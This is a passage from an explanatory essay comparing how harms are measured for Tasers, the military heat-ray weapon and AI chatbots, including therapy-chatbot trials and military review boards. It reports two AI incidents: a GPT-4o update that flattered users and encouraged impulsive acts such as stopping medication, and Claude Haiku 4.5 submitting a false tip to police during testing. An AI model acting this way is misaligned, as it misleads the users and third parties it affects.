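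Later research has not settled how dangerous Tasers are for vulnerable people. *Human Health Risks of Conducted Electrical Weapon Exposure*, a 2021 systematic review, cites a later count of 163 deaths in which the autopsy report listed the weapon as a cause or contributing factor. It concludes that existing studies establish neither a direct harmful effect on vulnerable groups nor that it is safe to use Tasers on them.

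Police records are now good enough to compare weapons. *Less-Lethal Weapons and Civilian Injury in Police Use of Force Encounters* analyses 2,348 incidents at 17 US agencies, including ones without injuries. Comparing weapons does not by itself show whether Tasers reduce the total number of injuries.

### How Britain monitors Tasers

British police have had to fill in a form for every use of a Taser. The government's scientists summarised the forms in quarterly reports to DOMILL, a committee that advised on the medical effects of less-lethal weapons. The reports covered people's estimated age, height and build, intoxication, and any known or suspected illnesses. From them, the committee learned how often Tasers were used and got some idea of how many of the people involved were susceptible. British statistics count drawing or aiming a Taser as a use even if the officer doesn't fire, so the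 injury rate per use differs from the rate per shock.

DOMILL's successor was the Scientific Advisory Committee on the Medical Implications of Less-lethal Weapons, or SACMILL. Its formal statements covered weapons "used in accordance with published operational guidance", a qualification similar to the American "used as intended". But the committee also asked what happened in practice. Its statement on the Taser 10, a new model that fires up to ten probes one at a time, is unusually clear about what the pre-release evidence could not establish.

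In a study sponsored by Axon, the manufacturer, researchers gave volunteers an eight-second shock. Five of the 22 people shocked through probes in their backs stopped breathing for all eight seconds, and two participants in the study fainted at the end. SACMILL considered both effects potentially dangerous because a long shock could cut off someone's breathing and a faint could cause a bad fall. It asked the government to report back if either was common in police use.

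SACMILL also made a prediction that could be checked against the annual statistics. The police hoped that the weapon's longer range would give officers more time to calm people down. If it did, SACMILL wrote, officers should fire probes in a smaller share of incidents. It called for at least 12 months of mandatory monitoring after authorisation, immediate notice of any adverse medical outcome, and a formal report within 18 months of the weapon's introduction.

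The government approved the Taser 10 in October 2025. By January 2026 it was asking whether a redesigned barb made the weapon significantly different. In independent tests, the new barb had gone an average of 4.1 mm deeper into skin, a large increase for a dart that was originally about 11 mm long. A new committee, which had replaced SACMILL in December, met in February to consider the question.

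In *MILLWEC barb change recommendations letter*, Deakin (2026) reports the committee's unanimous view that the change was not significant. The probes' speed and energy had not changed, and the older barb had left more marks on bone, so the committee thought the new shape probably made the barb hold in the skin at a greater depth without making the first impact deeper. This reading of the tests is plausible, but Deakin, who chairs the committee, also wrote that the lack of operational data made the judgement difficult. Axon had changed the product before the field record for the first version could be of much use.

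Britain's system is still much better than searching newspapers for deaths, because officers record uses as they happen and an expert committee says in advance which results would make it reconsider. The system's main weakness is that evidence accumulates only as fast as officers use the weapon, and the design may change in the meantime.

### The heat beam, still without a field record

The US military sent the Active Denial System to Afghanistan in 2010 but withdrew it the same year without using it on anyone. Also in 2010, the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department proposed installing a smaller version in a jail, and the ACLU objected. In 2018 officials suggested using the weapon against migrants at the Mexican border. Kirstjen Nielsen, who then ran the Department of Homeland Security, refused, according to *Hegseth approves testing of "heat ray" at the border* (Scribner, 2026).

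No one used the weapon in operations during these years, so the absence of operational injuries is not evidence that it is safe. Almost all the evidence on its harms still comes from trials on volunteers, who could leave.

In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed a memo lending one heat ray weapon to the Department of Homeland Security for seven months. *Pentagon grants DHS permission to test heat ray weapon* (Cohen and Alvarez, 2026) reports that the department may test it and develop tactics for possible use at the southern border. The approval does not cover deployment, and the memo bars Pentagon personnel from operating the weapon. The department's request did not specify where or how it would test the weapon, or how it might eventually use it.

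Under the arrangement, border agents who are new to the weapon will operate it instead of the people who know it best. The agents' department will write its own rules for when to fire. At Moody, even a crew trained on the weapon chose settings that predictably burned an airman. The Pentagon says that software upgrades, checklists and training have reduced the risk, but the training helps only if the new operators receive and follow it.

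The border also has hazards that the trials did not reproduce. Texas's entire border with Mexico follows a river, the Rio Grande. If agents aimed the beam at someone wading ashore, it could drive them back into deep or fast water, or cause a parent to let go of a child. Someone who drowned this way might have no burn, so the military's measure of risk might not include the death.

The department's record with other weapons gives some cause for concern. In the incidents collected by Physicians for Human Rights, its agencies were responsible for 64% of the misuse in which researchers could identify an agency. In some of those cases, officers used weapons on people who had no safe way out, which is the situation in which the beam is most dangerous. The 64% figure does not show that the department's officers misuse weapons more often than other officers, because the researchers were studying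 protests against the department's own operations and did not count correct uses.

The case for using directed energy at the border is that the alternatives may be worse. In July 2025 the Pentagon office responsible for less-lethal weapons published an article arguing for this use, and a border agency spokesperson told Scribner that new technology could save lives. The argument holds if agents would otherwise fire projectiles, but not if they would otherwise wait on the riverbank.

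Seven months of testing could produce useful evidence if the department recorded every shot, its distance and settings, the number of people in the beam, and what happened to them afterwards. At a river, the record would have to include where they went, because a list of burns alone would miss the most worrying outcome.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

Developers of hosted chatbots can count uses almost perfectly because every conversation passes through their computers, which gives them a large advantage over police forces. They find it much harder to learn whom a conversation has harmed, since they seldom hear what the user did next.

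On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published the following week, OpenAI said the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The BBC reported one user's claim that ChatGPT had endorsed their decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

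The update had done well on OpenAI's standard automatic evaluations, but none of those the company used to decide on a release measured flattery. Its safety tests focused mostly on malicious users and on questions about subjects such as suicide and health. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. In an A/B test, which compares people's responses to two versions, the small share of users who received the update seemed to like it.

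OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was the closest to real use, but it measured the wrong thing. People often enjoy flattery, so a model can score well because it flatters them. Running the same test on more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

The same confusion probably helped cause the problem. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought this new signal had weakened another that had been limiting flattery. If a model is trained to please people, a release test that measures whether it pleased them is unlikely to reveal that it pleases them too much.

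OpenAI responded quickly once the problem was obvious, taking a few days, far less time than it takes to recall a weapon from hundreds of police departments. But ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so even a short release could expose an enormous number of people. OpenAI's account gives no estimate of how many people the update harmed. The company knew how many conversations had taken place but had no follow-up that could have shown how many people were harmed.

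OpenAI said it would start testing for flattery before releases and would treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even if the A/B results were good. That addresses this fault, but an update can still change a product that people have already learned to trust, as happened with the Taser's new barb. OpenAI had made several major updates to GPT-4o's personality in under a year.

### The false tip to the police

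Harm can also go unnoticed when the developer itself runs the system. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed the case in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on actions its models took on real websites during tests and internal work.

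The police system marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little damage. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Their criticism was fair, because a false lead in a murder case could waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person, and the police can't correct a tip they don't know is false.

The two-month delay is more worrying than the tip. Anthropic was running the model itself and presumably had a record of what it did, so it had far more information than a police force has about someone who breathed tear gas and went home. But even a complete log helps only if a person or a reliable program searches it for the right thing. If a released product made a similar mistake ten times a day, it would make about 600 mistakes in two months before anyone began to fix it.

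Anthropic called the incidents' overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That should prevent this kind of accident, but it also makes the tests less like real use, where many people give models internet access. The company will need another way to find out how its models behave when they are online.

### Laws on reporting AI incidents

Several laws now require companies to report serious AI incidents, though they cover different companies and different harms:

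| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, in force for these models since August 2025 | Makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones | Serious incidents, including death and serious harm to health | Without undue delay |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the largest models | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
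| US medical device rules | Makers of regulated devices, including AI software that counts as a device | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | Usually 30 days |

A New York law that takes effect in January 2027 sets a 72-hour reporting deadline for developers of the largest models. The EU's AI Act has a separate reporting duty for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or medicine.

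California sets a high threshold for a "critical safety incident". One example is a developer losing control of a model and someone dying or being injured. Another is a catastrophic risk coming about, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from one incident. The false police tip would almost certainly not qualify, nor would flattery that worsens a user's depression.

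The EU's definition is broader because it includes incidents that lead to serious harm "directly or indirectly", so it could cover a user who stops taking medicine after a chatbot encourages them to. But the developer first has to learn that this happened and find a plausible link to the chatbot, so one that never follows up with its users will have little to report.

The medical rules are the most familiar model, and they would suit an AI that prescribes drugs if regulators classed it as a device. Many chatbots that people use for emotional support are sold as general-purpose products, so these rules may not cover them even when they do much the same job as a regulated device.

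These duties require companies to report individual cases, which don't give a rate by themselves. A regulator who receives 40 reports can't tell whether they came from 10,000 conversations or ten billion. From July 2027, a separate California law will require operators of companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. These counts will show how often a chatbot detected a possible crisis, but not how many it missed or what happened to the people it referred.

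## Less harm than what?

Whether a weapon prevented injuries or added to them depends on what officers would have done without it, so even a perfect count of the injuries it caused would not be enough to tell. Bleetman, Hepper and Sheridan (2022), in *The use of TASER devices in UK policing*, write that Britain introduced the Taser in 2003 to fill the gap between incapacitating sprays and firearms. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, says Tasers can reduce injuries when "properly used as an alternative to deadly force".

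Officers seldom fire guns, so a gun is usually the wrong baseline for a Taser, although the name "less-lethal" invites the same comparison. Firearms featured in only 2% of the 36,112 uses of force that Chicago police recorded between 2005 and 2015 (Ba and Grogger, 2018, *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force*). Without a Taser, an officer who fires one would usually have done something else, such as grabbing the person, using pepper spray, talking or waiting.

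### How a safer weapon can injure more people

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a police force has 1,010 tense encounters a year. Officers shoot someone in ten of them and talk or wait in the other 1,000. Serious injuries occur in 60% of the shootings and in 0.1% of the encounters where officers talk or wait. The force then buys a device that seriously injures 1% of the people it hits, one-sixtieth of the rate for shootings. Officers use it in two encounters where they would have shot someone and in all 1,000 where they would have talked or waited.

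| | Without the device | With the device |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shootings | 10, with 6 serious injuries | 8, with 4.8 serious injuries |
| Talking or waiting | 1,000, with 1 serious injury | None |
| Uses of the device | None | 1,002, with 10 serious injuries |
| All serious injuries | 7 | 14.8 |

Serious injuries double, even though the device is far safer than a gun and saves two people a year from being shot. Using the device instead of shooting prevents 0.59 serious injuries on average, while using it instead of talking adds 0.009. The device therefore causes more serious injuries than it prevents once it replaces more than about 65 conversations for every shooting.

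The answer can change if the police count only deaths. Suppose half of the serious gunshot injuries are fatal, the device kills one person in 10,000, and nobody dies when officers talk or wait. Deaths then fall from 3 a year to 2.5. A police chief who cares most about deaths would keep the device as it is, and one who cares about all serious injuries would restrict it. Using it only in place of a gun would reduce both deaths and serious injuries, but officers would have to judge within seconds whether they would otherwise have fired.

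### Tasers against other kinds of force

The best-known evidence in favour of Tasers and pepper spray compares them mainly with physical force. MacDonald, Kaminski and Smith (2009), in *The effect of less-lethal weapons on injuries in police use-of-force events*, analysed 24,380 cases from 12 US police departments and adjusted for differences between cases and between departments' policies. According to the Justice Department's summary of the study, *Effect of Less-Lethal Weapons on Injuries in Police Use-of-Force Events* (2009), a suspect's odds of injury were 65% lower with a Taser and 69% lower with pepper spray.

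A 65% fall in the odds of injury means a smaller fall in the risk. If half of suspects would otherwise be hurt, the odds are one to one. Reducing those odds by 65% makes them 0.35 to one, which is a risk of 26%. The risk therefore falls by about half, which is still a large benefit.

The results for officers are less clear. According to the study's abstract, officers' odds of injury were also lower when police used Tasers, but the National Institute of Justice reports no effect from Tasers and a 21% increase in the odds with pepper spray.

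MacDonald and colleagues also looked at two departments before and after they adopted Tasers. The suspect injury rate fell by more than half in Orlando and by 30% in Austin, though police in Orlando also began using force more often. Even if these are rates per incident, the total number of injured suspects in Orlando would have risen only if incidents had more than doubled. But neither city had a comparison group, so other changes at the time could explain part of the fall.

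A Taser quite plausibly hurts fewer people than a struggle on the ground, but researchers found no effect on suspects' injuries when they separately analysed one of the 12 agencies, the Richland County Sheriff's Department in South Carolina. "Other force" also covers too many things to be a useful comparator. *Injury rates following conducted electrical weapons and other less-lethal force modalities* (Nielsen, Munkholm and colleagues, 2025) reviews 19 studies of police force. In one of these, covering 13,913 cases, Tasers raised a suspect's risk of injury by a factor of 1.65 compared with physical force and tripled it compared with pepper spray, but cut it by 60% compared with a group of alternatives that included batons, bean bags, dogs and guns.

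The first two results depend partly on whether the small wounds from a Taser's probes count as injuries. Ba and Grogger cite a study in which 81% of people hit with a Taser were injured if the researchers counted probe wounds, and 32% if they did not.

Counting only severe injuries avoids most of this dispute. *Less-Lethal Weapons and Civilian Injury in Police Use of Force Encounters* estimates what would have happened if officers had used the same weapon in every encounter studied. Pepper spray would have hospitalized or killed 4% of people, Tasers 13% and police dogs 37%. Replacing dogs with Tasers will probably send fewer people to hospital, but replacing pepper spray with Tasers may send more.

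### When carrying a weapon leads to more force

All these studies start with encounters in which police used force, so they can't detect a conversation that turned into a fight because an officer was carrying a Taser.

Ariel, Lawes and colleagues (2019), in *The “Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect”*, tested for this with a randomised trial in the City of London, the capital's financial district. From June 2016 to June 2017 they randomly chose 400 shifts for a frontline officer to carry a Taser and compared them with 400 shifts without one. Police handled 5,981 incidents during the trial. Officers with Tasers used force 48% more often than officers on the shifts without them. Their colleagues without Tasers on the same shifts used force 19% more often, and the rate for the whole police force was 23% higher.

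Officers fired the Tasers only twice, so the trial is weak evidence about injuries from the shocks. It is good evidence that carrying Tasers led to more use of force, which in this trial included handcuffing and restraint. The University of Cambridge, where Ariel works, reported no increase in injured suspects.

Ariel and colleagues think that the sight of the weapon made suspects more aggressive, and they suggest hiding it. They point out that assaults on officers doubled, but only from three to six. If Tasers made no difference, chance alone would split nine assaults at least that unevenly about half the time. Complaints against the police fell from nine to five, which could also easily be chance.

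Control rooms may send officers with Tasers to the most dangerous calls, which could make Tasers appear to cause force that the calls required. In *The compounding effect*, an analysis of 1.33 million police calls, an officer with a Taser went to 84% of the most urgent calls and 8% of the least urgent. Officers used force other than a Taser in 3.1% of the most urgent calls and 0.07% of the least urgent. Control rooms can still do this within randomly assigned shifts, so it could explain part of the 48%. It cannot easily explain why colleagues without Tasers also used more force, since they should have been left with the calmer calls.

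The City of London is small, and police there rarely fired their Tasers. Chicago is a better test of what happens when a large department starts using them often. In March 2010, the Chicago police issued about 400 Tasers to patrol officers. Sergeants already had them, so Ba and Grogger used changes among sergeants to estimate what patrol officers would have done without them. They estimated that Tasers raised patrol officers' total use of force by about 10% over the first two and a half years, though the result was only marginally significant. Officers were less likely to be hurt in any given incident.

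The effect on civilians was unclear. Civilians were injured in 0.68 incidents a month per 100 patrol officers before the change and 0.78 afterwards. After the adjustment for sergeants, the estimates are compatible with anything from a 6% fall to a 27% rise. The city withheld information on how severe the injuries were, so minor and serious injuries counted the same.

In late 2012 the department bought a new Taser model and retrained its officers, with more material on health risks and legal liability. Ba and Grogger estimate that from then on, Tasers reduced the total use of force by 14%. But patrol officers were using force about as often as they had before they got Tasers, with 2.63 incidents a month per 100 officers compared with 2.59 before. The estimated reduction comes from comparing them with sergeants, whose rate had risen from 1.62 to 2.03. The reduction is real only if patrol officers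 would have followed the same trend as sergeants without Tasers.

### Do Tasers replace guns?

Ba and Grogger found no significant evidence that Tasers reduced police use of firearms in Chicago, and they reached the same conclusion in *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms* (2019). However, shootings are so rare that their 2018 estimates for the period after retraining are compatible with anything from a fall of more than 80% to a rise of about 20%. These estimates neither support nor disprove a claim that Tasers prevented many shootings.

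Other evidence suggests that officers do sometimes use Tasers instead of guns. Ba and Grogger describe a training exercise with 64 officers, half of whom had Tasers in addition to their usual weapons. Faced with potentially lethal resistance, 17 of the 32 officers without Tasers used their firearms, compared with seven of the 32 who had them, though officers may behave differently when the danger is real. Monroe, Hatz and Eck studied real shootings by comparing parts of the United States before and after federal appeals courts changed how strictly they limited Taser use. According to UC Merced's *Judicial Decisions on Electronic Control Devices and Police Escalation of Force* (2024), stricter rulings were associated with more people shot dead by police. This is a serious warning that restricting a less-lethal weapon can increase deaths, although it doesn't prove that the rulings caused the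 deaths.

A Taser can also lead to a shooting. Vaughn, Greene and Klinger (2023), in *Revenge Effects and Electronic Control Weapons*, found numerous cases in which a Taser's presence led officers to shoot someone they otherwise would not have. This could happen, for example, when an officer moves closer to use the Taser and it fails. In interviews described by the National Institute of Justice, Richland County officers said the weapon had malfunctioned or not had the desired effect in nine of 109 incidents. Cases like those in *Revenge Effects* show that the problem exists, but they cannot show whether Tasers cause more shootings than they prevent.

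### A therapy chatbot against a waiting list

People may use a therapy chatbot instead of a therapist, a friend, a general-purpose chatbot or nothing at all, so its effect on harm depends partly on what it replaces. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, reported the first randomised trial of a generative therapy chatbot. They gave the chatbot, Therabot, to 106 adults and put another 104 on a waiting list. All 210 had symptoms of depression or anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The trial excluded people in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis, according to its registry entry, hosted by Veeva.

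Therabot prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could go on using it for another four. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a critical review of the trial, gives the average fall in scores on a standard depression questionnaire:

| | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After four weeks | 6.13 points | 2.63 points | 3.50 points |
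| After eight weeks | 7.93 points | 4.22 points | 3.71 points |

A fall of five points or more counts as clinically meaningful. The Therabot group improved by more than that, but the waiting-list group improved about 43% as much at four weeks. Anxiety and concerns about weight improved too, with effects that researchers conventionally call large. Participants knew which group they were in, which may have made the Therabot users' own reports more favourable. About 27% of participants were already receiving other treatment, so being on the waiting list was not the same as receiving no care.

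Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) says that participants could trust and communicate with Therabot about as well as with a mental health professional. But the trial did not assign any participants to a professional. Heinz and colleagues call for later trials to compare Therabot with another active treatment and in-person therapy.

The safety result also depended on staff, who checked every reply after Therabot sent it and contacted participants when something went wrong. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies. Users sent an average of 260 messages each, so this was about one intervention per 1,000 messages. At the same rate per user, a service with a million users would need about 264,000 interventions. A company might release the chatbot without those staff, but the trial didn't test it that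 way.

As with Tasers, the total harm from a chatbot depends partly on how often people use it. Therabot's users talked to it on 24 days on average, while someone seeing a therapist once a week would have had about eight sessions by the end of the trial. A chatbot could therefore be safer per conversation than a therapist and still do more harm per patient.

Newer trials differ in what they compare AI with. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) compared a single chatbot session with only filling in questionnaires, an even weaker test than Therabot's. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), a study offered to 5,960 adults, used a harder test, comparing a plain chatbot with two versions of an AI that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the conversations as similarly safe in all three groups. This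 finding is useful to someone who would otherwise ask a plain chatbot, but it doesn't show that either kind of AI is safer than using no AI. Participants also answered the survey immediately after the conversation, before they could report what happened at the appointment.

The closest comparison with human care is Palmer (2026), an evaluation of a programme that combined AI with support from clinicians. Patients in the programme did about as well as people receiving care from humans. Clinicians spent an average of 1.6 hours in sessions with each programme patient, which could let a clinic treat many more people. But the clinicians were part of the treatment and could notice when someone was getting worse, so the result doesn't show that AI alone would be as safe.

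### Who would have seen a clinician?

As an invented example, suppose that over a year 60 in every 1,000 people with depression get seriously worse without treatment, 40 with a chatbot and 20 with a clinician. A trial comparing the chatbot with a waiting list would correctly show that it cuts serious deterioration by a third, but it would double the rate among people who would otherwise have seen a clinician.

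The chatbot's overall effect depends on who uses it. Suppose 10,000 people sign up. If 20% of them would otherwise have seen a clinician, the chatbot adds 40 cases of serious deterioration in that group and prevents 160 among the rest, for 120 fewer cases overall. If 60% would have seen a clinician, it adds 120 cases and prevents 80, for 40 more overall. The chatbot is equally good in both scenarios, and its maker could not learn from a trial against a waiting list which one applies.

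The difference between a chatbot and a clinician may be greatest for the people Therabot's trial excluded, because a clinician can arrange emergency care for a suicidal patient or recognise that someone is becoming psychotic.

A clinician is the wrong comparator for someone who can't see one. The Mental Elf cites a BBC report in which the head of an NHS mental health trust said waits for psychological therapy exceeded a year. For someone facing that wait, a chatbot that is worse than a therapist may still be much better than what they would otherwise get this year. Many people on the waiting list can already use a general-purpose chatbot, so a trial against one may be more informative for them than a trial against a therapist or against waiting without treatment.

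What people would otherwise have done can also change after release. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and recorded whether they would choose AI or a human to discuss personal issues. The conversations shifted people's preferences even when AI support wasn't better for them. If a chatbot makes its users less likely to look for human help, some people who started using it because they had no alternative may keep using it after a therapist becomes available.

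### The harm done by waiting

Delaying a release can also harm people. In the invented example, the chatbot prevents 20 cases of serious deterioration a year for every 1,000 people without care. If it could reach 100,000 such people, delaying it for another year of tests would result in 2,000 preventable cases. Nobody could tell afterwards which cases the chatbot would have prevented, whereas a newspaper can name a person whom a chatbot encouraged to commit suicide. A regulator who fears such a story may therefore demand too much evidence, and the study of Taser rulings suggests that this kind of caution can lead to deaths.

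The argument is strongest for people who have no other care, but it depends on the chatbot still providing the benefit seen in the trial when staff don't read every reply. It is much weaker for people who already have a good therapist, because they lose little by waiting for a better trial. A health service could offer the chatbot first to people on its waiting list, with the same staff checks as in the trial, because the comparison in the Therabot trial comes closest to fitting that group.

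## Who tests, who reviews and what the public can see

The US military paid for most of the research on the heat beam it hoped to use, Axon sponsored a study of its own Taser 10, and OpenAI tests its own models before it releases them. Developers know their products best and can fix the faults they find, but they also want the product to pass, which can influence how they interpret an ambiguous result. An outsider who can't repeat the tests has to rely on whoever reviewed them.

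### Nine levels of evidence

The Department of Defense has a nine-level scale, the Human Effects Readiness Level, for how much researchers know about a weapon's effects on people. Its 2012 instruction describes the levels roughly like this:

| Level | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | A theory, on paper, of how the weapon affects the body |
| 2 | Experiments on cells |
| 3 | A clearly identified mechanism, with dose studies in small animals planned or begun |
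| 4 | A mechanism that scientists accept, and small-animal studies relating dose to effect |
| 5 | Studies of effectiveness and safety in large animals |
| 6 | Confirmation of safety in large animals or primates, enough to justify limited laboratory studies on people |
| 7 | Tests of a prototype on people or surrogates under tightly controlled conditions |
| 8 | Tests of a mature prototype on people or surrogates in realistic field conditions |
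| 9 | Operational tests with people or surrogates, and data from live fire and actual use |

A surrogate is a stand-in for a person, such as a test dummy. Tests on surrogates count even at the top of the scale, so a weapon could reach level 8 without having been tested on a person.

The level measures how well a weapon's effects are understood rather than how safe it is, so a projectile that blinded people in well-documented operational tests could stand at level 9. A commander can still use the scale to tell whether a claim of low harm comes from experiments on people or on rats. The scale is less useful when researchers understand some of a weapon's harms much better than others. For example, the heat beam's effect on skin would probably rate level 8 after the field exercises, but much of the evidence on eye damage came from rabbits and monkeys.

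The instruction does not require a weapon to reach any particular level before troops use it. The scale only describes the research. This has some merit, since a soldier at a checkpoint who otherwise has only a rifle might do less harm with a level 5 weapon. But nothing in the scale prevents a programme from stopping at level 5 because it is late or short of money.

### The review board

The Human Effects Review Board is supposed to catch such cases. Its members come from the medical and safety offices of the armed services and Special Operations Command. Before each major decision about buying a weapon, they read the evidence and hear from the programme's manager and from specialists, who may not take part in the deliberations. The board then writes a memorandum on the quality of the evidence, the risks it sees and the research still needed.

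It is sensible to keep the manager out of the deliberations, but the chair's position is more awkward. The chair is the department's health effects officer for these weapons, manages the day-to-day work on their human effects, and reports to the director of the office that runs the joint weapons programme. The chair therefore assesses research that he or she helped to guide, while working for someone whose job is to get weapons developed. The instruction calls the board independent, but it is independent only of each weapon's manager, not of the programme as a whole. The board can also only advise, so the official who decides whether a weapon goes ahead may read the memorandum and approve the weapon anyway.

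"Combat developers", the offices that write requirements on behalf of the troops, decide how much injury is acceptable, and the board has no say in this either. In *Developing Non-Lethal Weapons*, Burgei, Foley and McKim (2015), who all worked for the Joint Non-Lethal Weapons Directorate, which runs the programme, give the example of a 5% probability of significant injury at defined ranges. They describe the figure as a specification that engineers build to, like a required range or weight. This makes the claim testable, which is a considerable advantage. But nobody in the procedure represents the people the weapon will hit, and the figure is chosen on behalf of the troops who will fire it.

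### What the auditors found in 2009

Much of this procedure was a response to criticism. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *DOD Needs to Improve Program Management, Policy, and Testing*. It found that the existing review board was required to review only the programmes that the directorate funded, so the Army or the Marine Corps could skip the review by paying for a weapon itself. Except for lasers, no policy required anyone to test a weapon's effects on the people it would hit.

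The military had brought almost all its less-lethal weapons into service through a shortened process for urgent needs, which let it skip most tests except those of the user's safety. Army officials told the auditors that their urgent safety assessment covered the soldier firing the weapon but not the target or bystanders. The Marine Corps could issue limited quantities of a weapon that had not met all its safety requirements.

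A rule like this makes some sense for rifles, which aren't expected to be safe for the people they hit. But less-lethal weapons are meant to limit harm to the target, so the tests of target safety that the urgent process omitted were the most important ones.

Commercial products could get even less scrutiny, because officials could use the manufacturer's test data instead of running their own tests. GAO warned that such data might be biased, come from conditions unlike military use, or misrepresent the results.

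The auditors also found that the department had never worked out how to decide what risk of death or serious injury was acceptable. In 2000, a team of senior officers and officials had recommended that the board adopt a method for assessing risk. Nine years later, the department had a draft scale that sorted injuries by the care they need, but it gave no probabilities, so designers could not use it to tell how often a weapon was allowed to cause a given injury.

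In its reply, the department agreed that it needed a method but opposed including thresholds for acceptable risk. It said military commanders, with legal advice, should decide what was acceptable. GAO agreed that commanders should decide but replied that they needed accurate information to do so. The department was partly right, because a risk that is tolerable when the alternative is shooting a driver is not tolerable for moving a peaceful crowd. But commanders make that judgement years after engineers have fixed the design, and the engineers need a numerical threshold to design to.

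The military's scientists had difficulty studying serious injuries because they couldn't use volunteers. One of their computer models predicted the risks of blunt impacts to different parts of the body, but the auditors noted that simulations can't cover every consequence, such as a broken rib that punctures a lung.

### The Taser the board had not reviewed

GAO's main example was the Taser. In 2002 the board reviewed the M26 Taser and recommended limited use. It relied largely on anecdotes and 20 years of police use, mostly on men. The board was concerned about the lack of unbiased, peer-reviewed research and would not give a stronger endorsement. In 2003 an Army safety office certified the M26 for urgent use.

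The Army then issued a different weapon, the X26E. Its pulses had a new waveform and increased muscle contraction by 5% compared with the M26. The board did not evaluate test results for the X26 until 2008, when people in the field were already using it, and it judged the research sufficient.

The X26E may well have been no more dangerous than the M26, and the auditors reported no injuries from the switch. But the Army issued the weapon before it had the board's answer. If the board had found a problem in 2008, the Army would have had to recall Tasers from its troops and find out who had already been hurt.

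Other parts of the military were more cautious. The Marine Corps barred the weapons until it had published a policy on them, and the Army's component of Central Command, which covers the Middle East, decided not to train its troops to use them. Meanwhile, equipment sets that included Tasers went to National Guard units in every US state.

### What changed in 2012

The Department of Defense's 2012 instruction closed several of these gaps. It requires every less-lethal weapons programme, whichever service pays for it, to go before the board. Every programme's developers must also assess their weapon's effects on people and treat its risk of significant injury as a key requirement, alongside its effectiveness.

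Two of the auditors' concerns remain. The department still has no general limit on acceptable risk, since each programme sets its own. Researchers normally have to assess a weapon's effects before engineers develop it for manufacture, but a programme that starts at a later stage only has to do so "as soon as practicable". Commercial products bought in a hurry start at a later stage, so the board might again see the data after the troops have the weapon.

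American troops in Iraq urgently needed dazzling lasers to warn drivers approaching checkpoints. Burgei and colleagues describe how experts from three military laboratories pooled existing research to work out the risks to eyes. In 2009, lasers still had to undergo tests of their effects on people before any soldier received them, however urgent the need.

The instruction still governed these weapons when the journal article *NATO and Intermediate Force Capabilities* (2022) appeared, but the article defines a significant injury slightly differently. Under the instruction, any injury that requires more than basic aid is significant, whereas the article includes such an injury only if it would become permanent without that care. A painful wound that a doctor treats, but that would have healed by itself, is therefore significant under the instruction's definition but not the article's.

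### The panel that reviewed the heat beam

The Active Denial System also had reviewers from outside the military. Kenny and colleagues, a panel of seven scientists, reviewed the research in 2002, 2004 and 2007. Most of them worked at universities, and their fields included physics, epidemiology and anaesthesiology. All seven took part in every review, though one missed part of the first. The directorate developing the weapon requested all three reviews and paid for the last one.

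The panel is worth taking seriously. Its first review led the Air Force laboratory to write a research plan. In 2002 one member, Marvin Ziskin, warned that reflections could increase people's exposure, and the researchers measured the effect the following year. Keeping the same members for each review helped, because they could check whether the laboratory had acted on their earlier criticism.

The panel also objected to some of the laboratory's conclusions. It said it was misleading to state that the environment has no impact, because humid air can weaken the beam by about 10% and heavy rain by about 25%. Its report describes the burns at Moody in more detail than the press did, including the pigskin grafts.

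This continuity is also a reason for doubt. In 2004 the panel urged the laboratory to test the beam in the field, and in 2007 it judged those tests, so it was partly assessing its own advice. By then its tone was warm, and one member remarked, "Other research endeavors should be so thorough." Kenny, the principal investigator, was also associate director of a university institute for non-lethal technologies. Another member had been a chief scientist at Armstrong Laboratory, which became part of the Air Force Research Laboratory in 1997. In a small field, most experts will have ties like these, and the panel listed its members' posts openly. More surprisingly, none of those posts was in eye medicine or burn care, although eyes and burns were the main concerns.

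Secrecy is a bigger problem for everyone outside the panel. Its report could not give the beam's range, size, power density at any distance or the time it takes to work, because the government had classified these details, along with the antenna's gain and some possible countermeasures. This was presumably because an enemy who knew the range, for example, could stay outside it.

But critics also need these numbers. Altmann had to infer the beam's maximum intensity from a limit in a test plan. To check that the burn at Moody was predictable, a reader would need to know the settings and the intensity they produced. The panel's conclusion that the weapon has a low probability of injury may be right, but the public has to take much of it on trust.

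The military could have published some useful evidence without revealing much sensitive information, such as how often crews in training chose settings that were too strong for the distance.

### When the researcher takes the maker's money

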